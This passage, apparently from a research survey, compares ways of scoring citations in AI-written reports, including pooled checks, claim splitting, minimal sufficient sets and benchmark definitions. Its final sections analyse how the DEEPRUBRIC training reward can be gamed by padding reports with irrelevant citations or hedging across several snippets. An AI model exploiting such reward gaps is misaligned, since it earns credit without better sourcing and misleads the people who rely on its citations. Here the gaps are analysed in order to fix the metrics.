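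The study offers limited evidence on this. Its judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, read all the text cited for a statement and decided whether that text supported the statement fully, partially or not at all. The researchers then judged 200 statements by hand without knowing the model or the size of the cited units, though they could see how long the text was. The table shows how often the judge agreed with the researchers on citation recall. The group sizes are inferred from the published percentages.

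| Sentences per cited unit | Statements | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 70 | 85.7% | 0.711 |
| 4–8 | 64 | 82.8% | 0.641 |
| 16–32 | 66 | 78.8% | 0.556 |

Agreement fell as the units grew, which is what distraction would produce. But the gap between the first and last groups is only about five statements, so it could easily be chance. The results also don't show whether the judge rejected or accepted too much. Even a 32-sentence unit has only about 700 words, far fewer than a long web page.

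Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B as a second judge on 35,926 statements. The correlation between the two judges' recall scores fell from 0.896 for single-sentence units to 0.863 for 32-sentence units. This decline is small, but both judges can be wrong even when they agree.

In an earlier experiment, Wojtasik and colleagues found that false acceptances were the more common error. They removed one of ten documents at a time and asked the judge whether the other nine supported the sentence. If the judge answered no, they counted the removed document as necessary. The table shows their English results.

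| Judge | Needed documents found (%) | Unneeded documents wrongly counted as needed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.5 | 0.6 |
| Command R+ | 50.0 | 1.8 |
| Bielik 2 11B | 49.5 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.9 | 1.7 |

GPT-4o missed a needed document in 40.8% of cases, meaning that it accepted the sentence without that document. In the merged tests, which used smaller pools, it accepted only 14.7% of the unsupported cases. It rarely counted an unneeded document as needed, an error that means it rejected a sentence even though all the evidence was present.

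The extra text may therefore have made these older judges more lenient, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable. The merged tests included sentences with altered facts, which may be easier to reject, and some documents labelled as needed may have been redundant. The paper also doesn't explain how it treated sentences that failed with all ten documents. If it counted no documents as needed for those sentences, the figures in both columns would be too low.

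Neither study varied the distance between the premises. A direct test would use sentences that need two known passages for support, then add irrelevant text before, after or between those passages without changing them. Wang and colleagues cite two 2023 studies which found that models struggle with information buried in a long input and that irrelevant text can distract them, but those studies did not test current citation judges.

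A pooled check should accept every sentence that the "any" rule accepts, but distraction can make it reject one. Suppose source 1 gives Harlow's enrolment in a 200-word abstract, and the writer also cites an 8,000-word report on Denby. The judge accepts "Harlow enrolled 412 patients" against source 1 but overlooks the figure when given both sources together. ALCE would then give the sentence a recall of 0 and both citations a precision of 0. Deleting the Denby citation would raise the sentence's recall and the remaining citation's precision to 1.

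Running both checks can reveal such cases. If one source passes alone but the pool fails, irrelevant text may have caused the judge to err, or another source may contradict the first. An editor needs to read the sources to tell which. A program that always kept the higher score would correct the judge's error but would also hide any real contradiction.

### What the tests cost

Suppose a sentence cites five sources of 8,000 tokens each. The sentence and the instructions add little, so the table counts only source text.

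| Test | Calls to the judge | Tokens per call | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled check | 1 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Each source alone | 5 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Leave-one-out tests | 5 | 32,000 | 160,000 |
| All three | 11 | – | 240,000 |

The pooled check and the separate checks process the same number of tokens, so they cost about the same when billing is by token. The leave-one-out tests are expensive because each one repeats four of the five sources. ALCE doesn't always need all five tests, so 160,000 tokens is the maximum.

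For n sources of L tokens each, the total for all three tests is

nL + nL + n(n − 1)L = n(n + 1)L

Token use doubles when the sources are twice as long and roughly quadruples when there are twice as many. Checking three 100-word ALCE passages takes only about 1,600 tokens. A report with 40 sentences like the one in the table would need up to 9.6 million tokens. Testing every subset of the five sources, as the redefined precision may require, would take 640,000 tokens per sentence.

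Splitting sentences into atomic claims adds more checks. *MiniCheck* gives the example of biographies of 110–150 words that contain 26–41 atomic claims. Checking each claim against five documents takes 130–205 calls. If each document had 8,000 tokens, checking one biography would take 1.0–1.6 million tokens, even without a pooled check.

Selecting three 100-word passages from each of the five sources would reduce the full set of tests from 240,000 tokens to about 12,000. The best-chunk method saves fewer tokens because it still processes all 40,000 source tokens once, in about 115 calls.

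### How the size of the cited unit affects the scores

The writer can also keep the pool small by citing a passage instead of a whole document. Wang and colleagues tested how large these passages should be. They divided each document into units of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and asked models to answer questions and cite the units. The models always received the whole document, so only the size of the citable units changed. The study used 585 English questions and produced 60,976 statements.

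The main score, citation F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The researchers measured recall with a pooled check that gave half credit for partial support. Precision was the share of cited units that contained relevant information. Because larger units contain more text, the researchers compared only statements that cited similar total numbers of sentences.

Citation F1 was always highest with units longer than one sentence. The researchers compared four models over four ranges of total cited text. The best unit size was four or eight sentences in 12 of these 16 comparisons, and 16 or 32 sentences in the other four. The best size improved F1 by 2–97% over the smallest size in the same comparison, with a median of 40%. Unit size had little effect on whether the answers were correct.

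The best size also depended on the task. The table shows citation F1 for Llama-3.3-70B on statements citing 16–31 sentences in total.

| Dataset | 2 sentences per unit | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 0.315 | 0.602 | 0.565 | 0.459 |
| LongBench-Chat (general questions) | 0.129 | 0.485 | 0.482 | 0.443 |
| GovReport (summaries of government reports) | 0.653 | 0.826 | 0.879 | 0.901 |
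| MultiFieldQA (factual questions) | 0.494 | 0.795 | 0.775 | 0.821 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that single sentences separate facts from the context needed to understand them, while large units distract the models with irrelevant text. The study's design may explain some of the decline with large units more simply, because a statement that cites 16–31 sentences in units of 16 can have only one citation. If the statement depends on two distant facts, as HotpotQA answers often do, a single unit is unlikely to contain both. GovReport's evidence tends to be in continuous blocks, so one large unit works well.

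The gains over small units may also be overstated, because a larger unit is more likely to include something relevant, which raises precision even if the model is no better at choosing evidence. The researchers correctly reply that this leniency can't explain why recall falls with the largest units, but it could still explain part of the rise in F1 from small to medium units.

Statements that cite the same amount of text may also not be comparable if their citation units differ in size. A statement needs only one citation to fall into the 8–15 sentence group with eight-sentence units, but at least eight with single-sentence units. A statement with that many citations may be unusually complex, or the model may have been unsure what to cite. For Llama-3.3-70B, the group has 1,077 statements with eight-sentence units and 339 with single-sentence units.

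Another test in the study avoids this selection problem. The researchers chose the best unit size for each dataset using half of the questions, then tested it on the other half. Depending on the model, citation F1 was 16–30% higher than with single sentences. The lenient precision score may still inflate these gains, but they are better evidence that single sentences are too small.

Unit size can also change which model scores highest. On statements citing 16–31 sentences, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.536 with two-sentence units, ahead of Llama-3.3-70B (0.398) and GPT-OSS-120B (0.393). With four-sentence units, the larger models scored 0.677 and 0.694, while the 8B model scored 0.547. Benchmark comparisons of models on citations therefore need to include the unit size.

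A unit of four to eight sentences has roughly 100–200 words, so ALCE's 100-word passages are at the lower end of that range. If a writer cited one such unit from each of three long web pages, the pool would have about 400–800 tokens instead of 32,000. The judge would also get only the passages the writer relied on, so it wouldn't have to search for them. A checker that needs to catch definitions or corrections elsewhere on the page would still have to read more than the cited passage.

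## Can partial credit, claim splitting or subset tests correct the errors?

Short passages make the judge's work easier, but they don't change the scoring rules. ALCE still gives no credit to two sources that repeat the same half of a sentence, and a strict per-citation check still rejects every comparison. Researchers have tried to fix these rules by adding a partial-support label, splitting sentences into atomic claims, and testing subsets of the citations.

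### Labels for partial support

A graded judge can output "full", "partial" or "none". *MAVIS* converts these labels to 1, 0.5 and 0 and uses them in both of its scores. Precision averages the scores of the sources judged separately, while recall scores the sentence against all its citations together. The table applies both scores to invented cases from earlier, assuming the judge makes no mistakes.

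| Sentence and citations | Label of each source | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow enrolled 412 patients and Denby 280 [1][2] | partial, partial | 0.5 | 1 |
| Harlow enrolled 412 patients, Denby 280 and Corran 150 [1][2] | partial, partial | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harlow's enrolment doubled because it relaxed its entry criteria (one source for each fact) | partial, partial | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harlow enrolled 412 patients [1][2] | full, none | 0.5 | 1 |

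The labels keep the complementary sources in the top row from scoring 0. But the same two labels appear when a figure has no source and when the writer invented the cause, so only the pooled score shows whether the parts cover the whole sentence. Half credit also gives complementary sources the same two scores as a sufficient source with padding. Full credit for partial support would separate those two cases, but the invented cause would then have perfect precision.

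Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification* that partial support was the hardest label for language models to predict, which they attribute to its unclear definition. Their judge was PaLM 2, now an old model, but a better model wouldn't make the definition clearer.

Xu and colleagues tested half credit on AttrScore, which judges each citation separately. With GPT-4o as the judge, giving "extrapolatory" citations 0.5 instead of 0 left the correlation with human ratings of statements almost unchanged (0.449 and 0.450). For whole answers, the correlation fell from 0.221 to 0.128. They assumed that an extrapolatory source is relevant but insufficient. If the judge also used the label for irrelevant sources, half credit would have rewarded citing them.

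### Splitting a sentence at its citation markers

*ALiiCE* (2024) gives each group of citation markers its own claim. The method relies on a dependency tree, a diagram of a sentence's grammar in which each word hangs from the word it depends on. It works as follows:

1. Remove the markers and build the tree.
2. Match each group of markers to the nearest word, preferring the word before it.
3. For two such words, find their lowest common ancestor, the deepest point in the tree that has both words at or below it.
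4. To form one group's claim, delete the branch that leads to the other group's word. If that word is itself the common ancestor, or its branch comes earlier in the sentence, put this group's own branch in the ancestor's place instead.
5. Turn the remaining words back into text and apply ALCE's recall and precision to that claim, using only that group's sources.

One sentence from the experiments names the characters who die in a plane crash on *Grey's Anatomy* as "Dr. Lexie Grey [1][2] and Dr. Mark Sloan [3][4][5]". The method produces one claim for each doctor, and both claims keep the words about the crash.

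Claim splitting corrects several earlier errors if the writer puts the markers in the right places. In "Harlow enrolled 412 patients [1][registry] and Denby 280 [2]", every source supports the claim it is attached to, so precision is 1, whereas ALCE gives 1/3. Splitting also catches swapped links. In a real answer the paper examines, one source supports both halves of a sentence and another supports only the second half. ALCE marks the narrower source as redundant, while the split version gives it credit.

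The table shows scores on ASQA for answers with citations inside a sentence. Each model received five passages.

| Model | Recall, ALCE | Recall, ALiiCE | Precision, ALCE | Precision, ALiiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80.4 | 75.4 | 67.2 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4 | 76.0 | 69.3 | 66.1 | 75.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 60.3 | 56.9 | 57.9 | 64.3 |

The paper attributes this pattern to a "higher decision threshold". That explanation fits a classifier's recall and precision, but citation recall and precision are different measures. Recall probably falls because each claim is checked only against the sources at its own marker, and some of the evidence is at another marker in the same sentence. Precision rises because a source is no longer judged alongside sources cited for other parts of the sentence.

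Parsing mistakes seem to matter little. In one case, the parser turned a list of radiological signs into the claim that the signs "include gas Deuel 's halo sign". When the researchers had GPT-3.5 tidy every claim and repeated the entailment test, the verdict changed for only 5 of 1,935 claims on ASQA and 32 of 3,923 on ELI5. Clumsy wording therefore rarely affected the verdict, but this check could miss claims split in the wrong place, because they could still read well and get the same verdict twice.

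Agreement with annotators on ASQA averaged a kappa of 0.71 for recall and 0.62 for precision. ALCE's kappas were similar for recall and lower for precision, but they came from different answers, so the comparison is rough.

A bigger limitation is that the method needs citation markers inside the sentence. When they all come at the end, they form one group that is checked against the whole sentence, which gives the same result as ALCE. The prompt asked models to place citations directly after the facts, yet only 7.5–30.2% of ASQA answers had any inside a sentence. Careful placement can even make the scoring of comparisons worse. In "Harlow enrolled more patients [1] than Denby [2]", source 1 would probably have to support "Harlow enrolled more patients" without the Denby figure.

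### Passing every citation to every claim

MuRGAt, the benchmark in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, splits sentences by content. A language model first discards sentences that report reasoning rather than something observable in the video or audio. It then breaks each remaining cited sentence into atomic claims and replaces pronouns with names. Each claim receives the sentence's whole citation set, unless markers inside the sentence tie a citation to one part. A pooled check tests whether the set supports the claim, and a second check identifies the citations the claim needs.

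The worked case is the earlier sentence about the convention that repulsive forces are positive, which cites one audio segment and one image.

| Atomic claim | Pooled check | Audio | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repulsive forces are positive | Supported | Needed | Needed |
| The video defines a convention | Supported | Needed | Not needed |

Recall is 2/2 = 1.0, and precision is 3/4 = 0.75. The paper offers this as evidence that the protocol treats sentences with several sources fairly. But ALCE's rule would give the same sentence a precision of 1, because neither segment alone supports the whole sentence. The image loses credit only because the splitter produced a claim that can be supported without it.

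The loss is larger for "Harlow enrolled 412 patients and Denby 280 [1][2]". Two claims with two citations each make four pairs, of which only two are useful, so precision is 0.5. For k claims that each have one source, precision is k/k² = 1/k, so a sentence with five well-sourced facts would score 0.2. An evaluator can avoid this by crediting a citation once if any claim in the sentence needs it. Precision is then 1 for the complementary sources and still 0.5 for the padded sentence.

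This problem affects a minority of sentences in the human-annotated sample, where only 89 of 600 (14.8%) had several citations. In 71 of those 89 (79.8%), all the citations came at the end, and annotators assigned the full set to every claim. This is the paper's justification for passing the whole set on to each claim. But a claim may not need every citation assigned to it. In the worked case, the citations also come at the end, and one of the claims doesn't need the image.

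The human and automatic tests for precision also differ. Annotators ticked the segments that a claim strictly required, whereas the automatic judge assessed each segment on its own. A strict judge would therefore reject both segments for the claim about repulsive forces, although a person would mark both as needed.

Annotators agreed with each other on 86.1% of the support judgements. Across 80 responses, the automatic scores correlated with human scores at 0.65 for precision, 0.59 for recall and 0.86 for the overall score. The overall score multiplies citation quality by coverage, the share of checkable sentences that have a citation. Coverage correlated at 0.97, so much of the 0.86 probably comes from detecting whether citations are present. When Gemini-3-Pro rated whole sentences, the correlations were 0.54 for precision and 0.50 for recall, so splitting helped, but the gain was not large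 for a sample this size.

### Comparisons are already atomic

After splitting, a checker must still choose whether to test each atomic claim against its sources separately or pooled. The table gives the share of claims that pass, assuming a perfect judge. "Separate" means that at least one source must support the claim on its own.

| Sentence | Atomic claims | Split, then separate | Split, then pooled |
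|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow enrolled 412 patients and Denby 280 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Harlow enrolled more patients than Denby | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harlow and Denby enrolled 692 patients in total | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The trial that Dr Osei led enrolled 412 patients | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harlow enrolled 412 patients, Denby 280 and Corran 150, with no Corran source | 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Once split, the conjunction passes both checks. The comparison, the total and the inference about Dr Osei can't be split as written, so they pass only if the checker pools the sources after the splitting step. The sentence with the missing Corran source scores 0 when checked whole. Splitting it gives credit for the two supported figures and shows which figure needs a citation.

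A careless split can also introduce an error. "Harlow's enrolment doubled because it relaxed its entry criteria" contains two facts and a causal link. If the splitter returns only the two facts, both pass and the unsupported link is never checked. The splitter has to make the link a separate claim, which then fails. The same applies to words such as "despite" and "consistently".

MuRGAt's filter would discard, before any check, a sentence that begins "Therefore, Harlow was the larger trial", because it reports reasoning. This suits a benchmark about observations, but it removes some of the sentences that most need a pooled check.

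### Crediting every minimal sufficient set

Splitting claims doesn't help when sources repeat each other and the checker tests each source by removing it. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied how often documents repeat evidence in MMDocRAG, a benchmark in which models cite quotes from long documents with text and images. In 28% of 196 questions, a quote outside the official answer key was enough to establish a required fact. In 52%, at least one fact had two or more supporting quotes.

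Crediting the copies swapped the order of 11% of pairs among 65 competitive systems and dropped Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 9th to 19th in the full list of 91. An AI model made the original labels, although two people independently reviewed 60 questions across this benchmark and another.

Yuan and colleagues also hid evidence from four models to see whether their answers changed. On questions whose evidence had copies, 41–56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the researchers hid the official location but not when they hid every copy. A source can therefore be sufficient without being necessary, and a leave-one-out test measures only necessity.

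Li and colleagues define minimal sufficient sets, which avoid this confusion. A minimal sufficient set is a set of sources that together entail the sentence, but no longer do so if any one of them is removed. One sentence can have several such sets. Li and colleagues use them to select evidence, but a scoring rule can also be derived from the definition, in which a citation is useful if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. They did not test this rule.

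| Case | Minimal sufficient sets | ALCE precision | Precision by minimal sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow enrolled 412 patients and Denby 280 [1][registry][2] | {1, 2}, {registry, 2} | 1/3 | 1 |
| Harlow enrolled 412 patients, Denby 280 and Corran 150 [A][B][C] | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | 0 | 1 |
| Harlow enrolled 412 patients [1][2] | {1} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Harlow enrolled more patients than Denby [1][2] | {1, 2} | 1 | 1 |

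The rule gives full credit in the two cases that ALCE gets wrong, and it still flags the padding. With a perfect judge, it also matches the subset rule that Qian and colleagues described, as long as adding text never cancels support:

- If a citation c belongs to a minimal set M, the rest of M fails without c and succeeds with it. That is what the subset rule requires.
- If some set S fails but S plus c succeeds, remove sources from S plus c until no more can go. The remaining set must contain c. Otherwise it would be part of S, and S would have succeeded.

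Unlike a score, the list of sets also tells an editor which citations can replace each other.

The search takes a lot of computation, since five sources already have 31 subsets to test. Li and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They recommend their own search for building datasets, not for live products.

The search saves work by testing single sources first, then combining only those labelled "partial", and stopping at the smallest number of sources that supports the sentence. Both shortcuts cause problems in scoring. If a sentence cites two trials, sources 1 and 2, along with review A, which covers both, the search stops at {A} and never credits {1, 2}. For the Harlow–Denby comparison, a judge might label each source "none" because neither compares the trials, and the search would then never test the pair.

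Even so, the search worked better than simply asking the same language model to list the evidence. Its top group exactly matched one chosen by annotators for 64.0% of Wikipedia claims and 59.1% of biomedical claims, compared with 45.6% and 24.3% for the direct request. Annotators rarely find every valid group, so some of the mismatches may have been correct.

A judge that makes mistakes gets more opportunities to do so as the number of subsets grows. Suppose that source 1 supports a sentence and the other four citations are padding. ALCE tests each padding citation alone, which gives four chances of a false acceptance. The minimal-set rule also tests every combination of the four, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15. If the judge makes no false rejections and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one padding citation gets credit is:

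| False acceptances per test | ALCE | Minimal sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 14.0% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 53.7% |

The real difference is probably smaller, because a judge's verdicts on overlapping subsets tend to agree. False rejections also cause errors. If the judge wrongly rejects source 1 alone but accepts sources 1 and 2 together, the pair looks minimal and source 2 gets credit even though it is padding.

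*DeepTRACE* (2025) avoids subset tests by judging each source separately. It records which sources support which statements in a table, then calculates the share of listed sources needed to cover all the relevant statements. This accounts for duplicate sources and requires only one verdict for each pair of statement and source. But it treats a statement as unsupported if no single source supports it, including every comparison that needs evidence from two sources.

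### Is entailment by the cited passages the right test?

Xu and colleagues object to the shared goal of these corrections. Their example of the film script and the physics book shows that a reader can't tell from the cited passages alone that the writer passed over a better source. Their evidence comes from annotators who edited citations before rating them. The shares below cover all the annotators' decisions.

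| Decision | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Keep the citation | 67.8 |
| Add missing evidence | 11.3 |
| Delete an irrelevant citation | 6.9 |
| Add a source for extra credibility | 6.7 |
| Delete a redundant citation | 4.5 |
| Add a more helpful source | 1.4 |
| Delete a citation because another source is better | 1.3 |

Tests on the cited passages can detect missing evidence, irrelevance and redundancy, which make up 22.7 of the 32.1 percentage points of changes, or about 71%. The objection is correct but applies only to the other 29%, which depend on what else the writer could have cited.

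Some of the weak agreement between entailment scores and human ratings also comes from the model that judges entailment. On single statements, the T5 model's recall score correlated with the ratings at 0.41, compared with 0.61 for LQAC, a similar metric that uses GPT-4o. The metric that Xu and colleagues propose reached 0.73. LQAC also treats partial support differently, so the better judge may not explain its whole gain over T5.

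When the researchers left out statements without citations, all three correlations fell, to 0.23 for T5, 0.33 for LQAC and 0.47 for their own metric, which was still the highest. Part of the agreement in the main comparison therefore came from detecting missing citations.

The strongest reply is that users need an entailment test to know whether the cited sources confirm a sentence. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that commercial search engines show users only those sources. If a single rating also covers source quality, a user can't tell from a low score whether the support or the source quality failed. A system's developer, who can see everything the system retrieved, has good reason to measure both and report them separately.

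The two approaches agree on incomplete support. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence compares network hubs with switches, but its citation covers only the hubs, and no retrieved source covers the switches. Xu and colleagues would deny this sentence the top rating, even though it has the best available citation, because the citation may lead readers to trust the whole sentence. The sentence would also fail a pooled check.

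### A combined procedure

An evaluator can combine the useful parts of these methods in three steps. In the invented example "Harlow enrolled 412 patients, more than Denby [1][registry][2][Corran]", the last source covers only the Corran trial.

1. **Pool the sources.** Test the sentence against all four together. It passes. If it had failed, the evaluator would test each source alone, since a pass there suggests distraction or a contradiction. Otherwise, the third step can show which part lacks support.
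2. **Find the needed sources.** Run ALCE's precision tests first. They credit only source 2, for a precision of 1/4. Any citation that ALCE credits also belongs to a minimal set, so only the other three need subset tests. Source 1 and the registry each complete a set with source 2 and regain their credit. The Corran source belongs to no set, so precision is 3/4.
3. **Record which source supports which part.** Split the sentence, keep the comparison as a separate claim, and give each claim the full citation set.

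The third step produces this record:

| Claim | Sources that suffice |
|---|---|
| Harlow enrolled 412 patients | Source 1, or the registry |
| Harlow enrolled more patients than Denby | Source 2 with either source 1 or the registry |

An editor can now delete the Corran link and knows to keep at least one source for Harlow. If the writer had placed citation markers inside the sentence, comparing them with the record would show any swapped links. Most sentences have one citation and need only the pooled check, so only sentences with several citations need the extra calls.

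A writing system could also keep such a record as it works. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes CAMS, a summarisation system that ties each claim to its evidence and groups related claims across documents. In a test where the content of the summaries was already given, CAMS found 64% of the supporting sources for claims with support in two or more documents, at 75% precision. An earlier system, Attribute First, found 38%. A control that always cited two sources found 57%, but at only 55% precision, so CAMS didn't succeed just by citing more. Without the grouping step, CAMS found only 31%.

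## Which check do current benchmarks and training rewards use, and what does it encourage?

Most recent evaluations of research agents report one or two simple citation scores instead of running a combined procedure like this. Scores with similar names can follow different rules. The rule matters even more in training, because a model learns to write whatever scores well.

### How five evaluations define citation quality

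Earlier sections mentioned two of the five, *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* and *DeepScholar-Bench*. In the third, *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 130 research questions. In the fourth, *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked systems for expert reports on 50 tasks. In the fifth, *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 360 reports from nine systems.

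| Evaluation | Scheme | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* | Per-citation, averaged | The judge tests a claim "independently against each source" and gives 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none |
| Onweller and colleagues, "Fact Check" | Per-citation, averaged | Each pair of claim and citation scores 1, or 0 if the facts are "contradicted, absent, or uncertain" |
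| Han and colleagues, "Citation Support" | Per-citation, on atomic claims | The share of "citations that correctly support the corresponding claim" |
| *DeepScholar-Bench*, "Citation Precision" | Per-citation, partial support counts | A citation passes if its source "supports at least one claim made in the accompanying sentence" |
| *DeepScholar-Bench*, "Claim Coverage" | Pooled over the sentence and its neighbours | A sentence passes if the sources "support all claims made in the sentence" |
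| Wu and colleagues | Pooled | "Joint evidence may support a claim, but do not infer missing premises" |

Onweller et al. and Wu et al. both take some of their questions from an older benchmark, DeepResearch Bench. According to Han et al., that benchmark checks only the claims in a report that have an explicit citation.

The next table applies the six definitions to three of the invented sentences, assuming the judge makes no mistakes. All three sentences accurately reflect their sources, and the only fault is the unnecessary second citation in the last column.

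| Score | Harlow enrolled 412 patients and Denby 280 [1][2] | Harlow enrolled more patients than Denby [1][2] | Harlow enrolled 412 patients [1][2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, average on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 or −1 | 0 |
| Onweller and colleagues, Fact Check | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Han and colleagues, Citation Support | 50% or 100% | 0% if each source is tested alone | 50% |
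| *DeepScholar-Bench*, Citation Precision | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| *DeepScholar-Bench*, Claim Coverage | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wu and colleagues | Supported | Supported | Supported |

The sentence with two complementary sources can score anything from 0% to 100%, although nothing is wrong with it. Its Citation Support is 50% if both citations stay attached to each of its two atomic claims, and 100% if each claim is paired only with the source that supports it. Han and colleagues check claims in groups that share a source, so they seem to test one source at a time, but it's unclear from their formula how to treat a claim that needs two.

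Citation accuracy figures from different benchmarks therefore aren't comparable. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on Onweller and colleagues' Fact Check, and Qwen's research system gave fully supporting sources for 69% of the pairs in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*. Even with identical questions, the gap wouldn't show which system cites better.

### What the partial-support label hides

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* gives two citation scores for each system, the average support and the share of pairs with full support. Full support counts as 1 in the average, partial support as 0 and no support as −1, so the average equals the share with full support minus the share with none. The shares with partial support and no support can therefore be calculated from the two scores, to within about a percentage point. The systems date from 2025.

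| System | Full support (%) | Partial support (%) | No support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71 | 7 | 22 |
| Qwen | 69 | 17 | 14 |
| Perplexity | 56 | 30 | 14 |
| Gemini | 55 | 36 | 9 |

Gemini has the lowest shares of both fully supporting and useless citations. The 36% of its pairs that are partial could come from sentences that claim more than their sources do, which would count against the system, or from sentences that combine several sources correctly, which would count in its favor. Only a pooled check on the same sentences could distinguish these explanations.

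A result from Onweller and colleagues is ambiguous in the same way. They raised the limit on tool calls per question from 2 to 150 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. As the limit rose, GPT-5.4's Fact Check score fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude's from 80% to 58%. The share of citations on the right topic stayed above 92%. The researchers conclude that too much information makes models worse at reporting facts.

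That may be true, but a model that has read more sources may also combine more of them in each sentence. Fewer sources would then support a whole sentence alone, which would produce the same pattern even if every source was relevant and every claim was supported. The program that pairs sentences with citations could add to the effect. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so one source may have to support several sentences. Neither effect seems large enough to explain a fall to 17%, but the size of the real decline is unknown without a pooled score.

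### Claims without their own citation

In the reports that Han and colleagues examined, 37.5% of the checkable claims had no citation of their own and relied on one elsewhere. *DeepScholar-Bench* accepts any source from a nearby sentence, but Han and colleagues have a language model identify the earlier sentence that a claim depends on and use that sentence's citations.

They compared the two approaches on 131 such claims, using experts' links as the standard. The language model's choices overlapped with the experts' more than any fixed window did (a Jaccard index of 0.71, where 1 means identical sets). A wide window found up to 93% of the right citations but also picked up many irrelevant ones. Those irrelevant citations only add text for the judge to read in a pooled check, but each one counts as a failure in a per-citation check.

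The judge that Han and colleagues chose for these checks is probably too strict. Experts had labelled 82 claims as supported and 5 as unsupported, and the judge's verdicts matched theirs on 67 of the 87 (77.0%). Because only 5 claims were unsupported, at least 15 of the judge's 20 errors were rejections of supported claims. One likely cause is that it read only the two most relevant chunks of the evidence, each about 1,000 tokens long. With four chunks, agreement rose to 79.3%. The judge's accuracy was 88.5% on claims that the researchers had altered to make them false.

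Wu and colleagues have their judge give separate verdicts on the citation and the fact, which a wide pool would mix. For the citation, the judge uses only the sources cited in the passage. For the fact, it may also use sources found by a new search, but its instructions forbid using those extra sources to excuse a bad citation. A claim with a wrong link but good evidence elsewhere therefore gets two different labels.

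However, these verdicts have little influence on the benchmark's results. The judge checks only claims that could affect a comparison between reports, and its verdicts affect the score only through other criteria. The evaluator matched 69 of 80 human preferences both with and without the verdicts.

### How one training reward scores citations

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs and learns to imitate the ones that earn higher rewards. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, trace citation rewards back to WebGPT, which learned from people's preferences between cited answers. They also describe a 2022 system by Menick and colleagues that used a per-citation check as its reward. A separate model predicted, yes or no, whether each quoted passage supported its claim.

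*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a pooled check. Its 8-billion-parameter model writes eight reports for each question, and training moves the model towards the reports that score higher than the others in the group. Half of the reward comes from criteria written for that question, 20% from citations, and the rest from output format and the number of searches.

The citation reward works as follows:

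1. A program splits the report into claims. Each claim in a citation tag keeps the sources named in that tag.
2. For recall, a judge reads all the claim's snippets joined together. It gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.
3. For precision, the judge reads the same joined snippets and decides whether they contain key information from the claim. The answer is 1 or 0.
4. The program calculates each claim's F1 from these two scores and averages F1 over all claims.
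5. The citation reward is 0.6 × mean F1 + 0.4 × layout score.

The layout score depends on whether the source IDs are valid, whether the cited text is long enough, and how the citations are spread through the report. It also includes the term min(k/6, 1), where k is the number of distinct valid sources in the report. With valid IDs and cited text of sufficient length, the formula is

layout = 0.7 + 0.1 × spread + 0.2 × min(k/6, 1)

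Suppose a report's only sentence is "Harlow enrolled 412 patients and Denby 280 [1][2]" and its spread is 0.5. If the writer then adds a valid citation to an irrelevant page, the spread stays at 0.5.

| | Two good citations | With an irrelevant third |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 |
| F1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layout score | 0.7 + 0.05 + 0.067 = 0.817 | 0.7 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.850 |
| Citation reward | 0.6 + 0.327 = 0.927 | 0.6 + 0.340 = 0.940 |
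| ALCE precision, for comparison | 1 | 2/3 |

The padding leaves F1 unchanged and raises the citation reward by 0.013, because the layout score increases with each new source up to the sixth. The total reward rises by only about 0.003. Once a report has six sources, as most long reports do, adding another irrelevant link does not change the reward.

Padding a claim with extra citations doesn't lower the reward because the judge rates the snippets as a group when scoring precision. One caption in the paper describes judging each snippet, but the prompt includes them all together and the formula allows only one precision value per claim. If the judge rated each snippet separately, the third citation would lower precision to 2/3, F1 to 0.8 and the citation reward to 0.82. That small change would penalize padding without affecting the two complementary sources, since each contains key information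 from the claim.

As published, the precision step has almost no effect on F1. Snippets that fully or partly support a claim must also contain some of its key information, so a consistent judge gives precision 1 whenever recall is above 0. When recall is 0, F1 is 0 whatever the precision. Recall alone therefore determines whether the claim's F1 is 1, 2/3 or 0.

### Hedging, invented links and filler

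The gain from the layout term is tiny, but pooling creates a larger incentive to cite several sources when the model is unsure which one is right. Suppose that exactly one of three snippets supports a claim and the other two are irrelevant. The model assigns the snippets probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% of being the supporting one. The table compares the expected F1 under this reward with the F1 from ALCE's recall and precision.

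| Snippets cited | Chance that the right one is included | Expected F1, Zhu and colleagues | Expected F1, ALCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The likeliest | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The two likeliest | 80% | 0.80 | 0.53 |
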